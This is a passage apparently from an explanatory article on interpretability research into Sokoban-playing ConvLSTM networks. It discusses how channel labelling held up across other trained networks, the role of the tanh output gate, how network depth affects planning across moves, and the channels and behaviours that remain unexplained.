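The averaging results come from a single trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues checked four others, trained from different random starting weights, using an automatic method that labels each channel by how well it predicts future moves. All four had short-term and long-term channels, and weights that extend routes. Most also showed clear competition between directions. The labels are imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.74 for finding box and agent channels. The researchers did not report the averaging test on these four networks, but the similarities make it plausible that their cell states are nearly dispensable too.

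The tanh output gate may partly explain the result. Its values can be positive or negative, so it can supply signed content much as the candidate does, which leaves less for the cell state to carry. Training the same design with a sigmoid output gate and repeating the test would show whether this matters.

A network's depth may also affect how much information it has to carry between moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied probes for the agent's moves to four other Sokoban-playing ConvLSTM networks with one to eight layers. The networks solved nearly the same share of levels. The shallower ones seemed to make up for planning less within each move by continuing to plan over the next few moves. The comparison did not separate the cell state c from the hidden state h.

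The account of the plan is incomplete even in the best-studied network. The 21 unlabelled channels make up more than a fifth of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent interrupts its work on one box to move another, or why shifting its starting position by one square sometimes changes the route it chooses.
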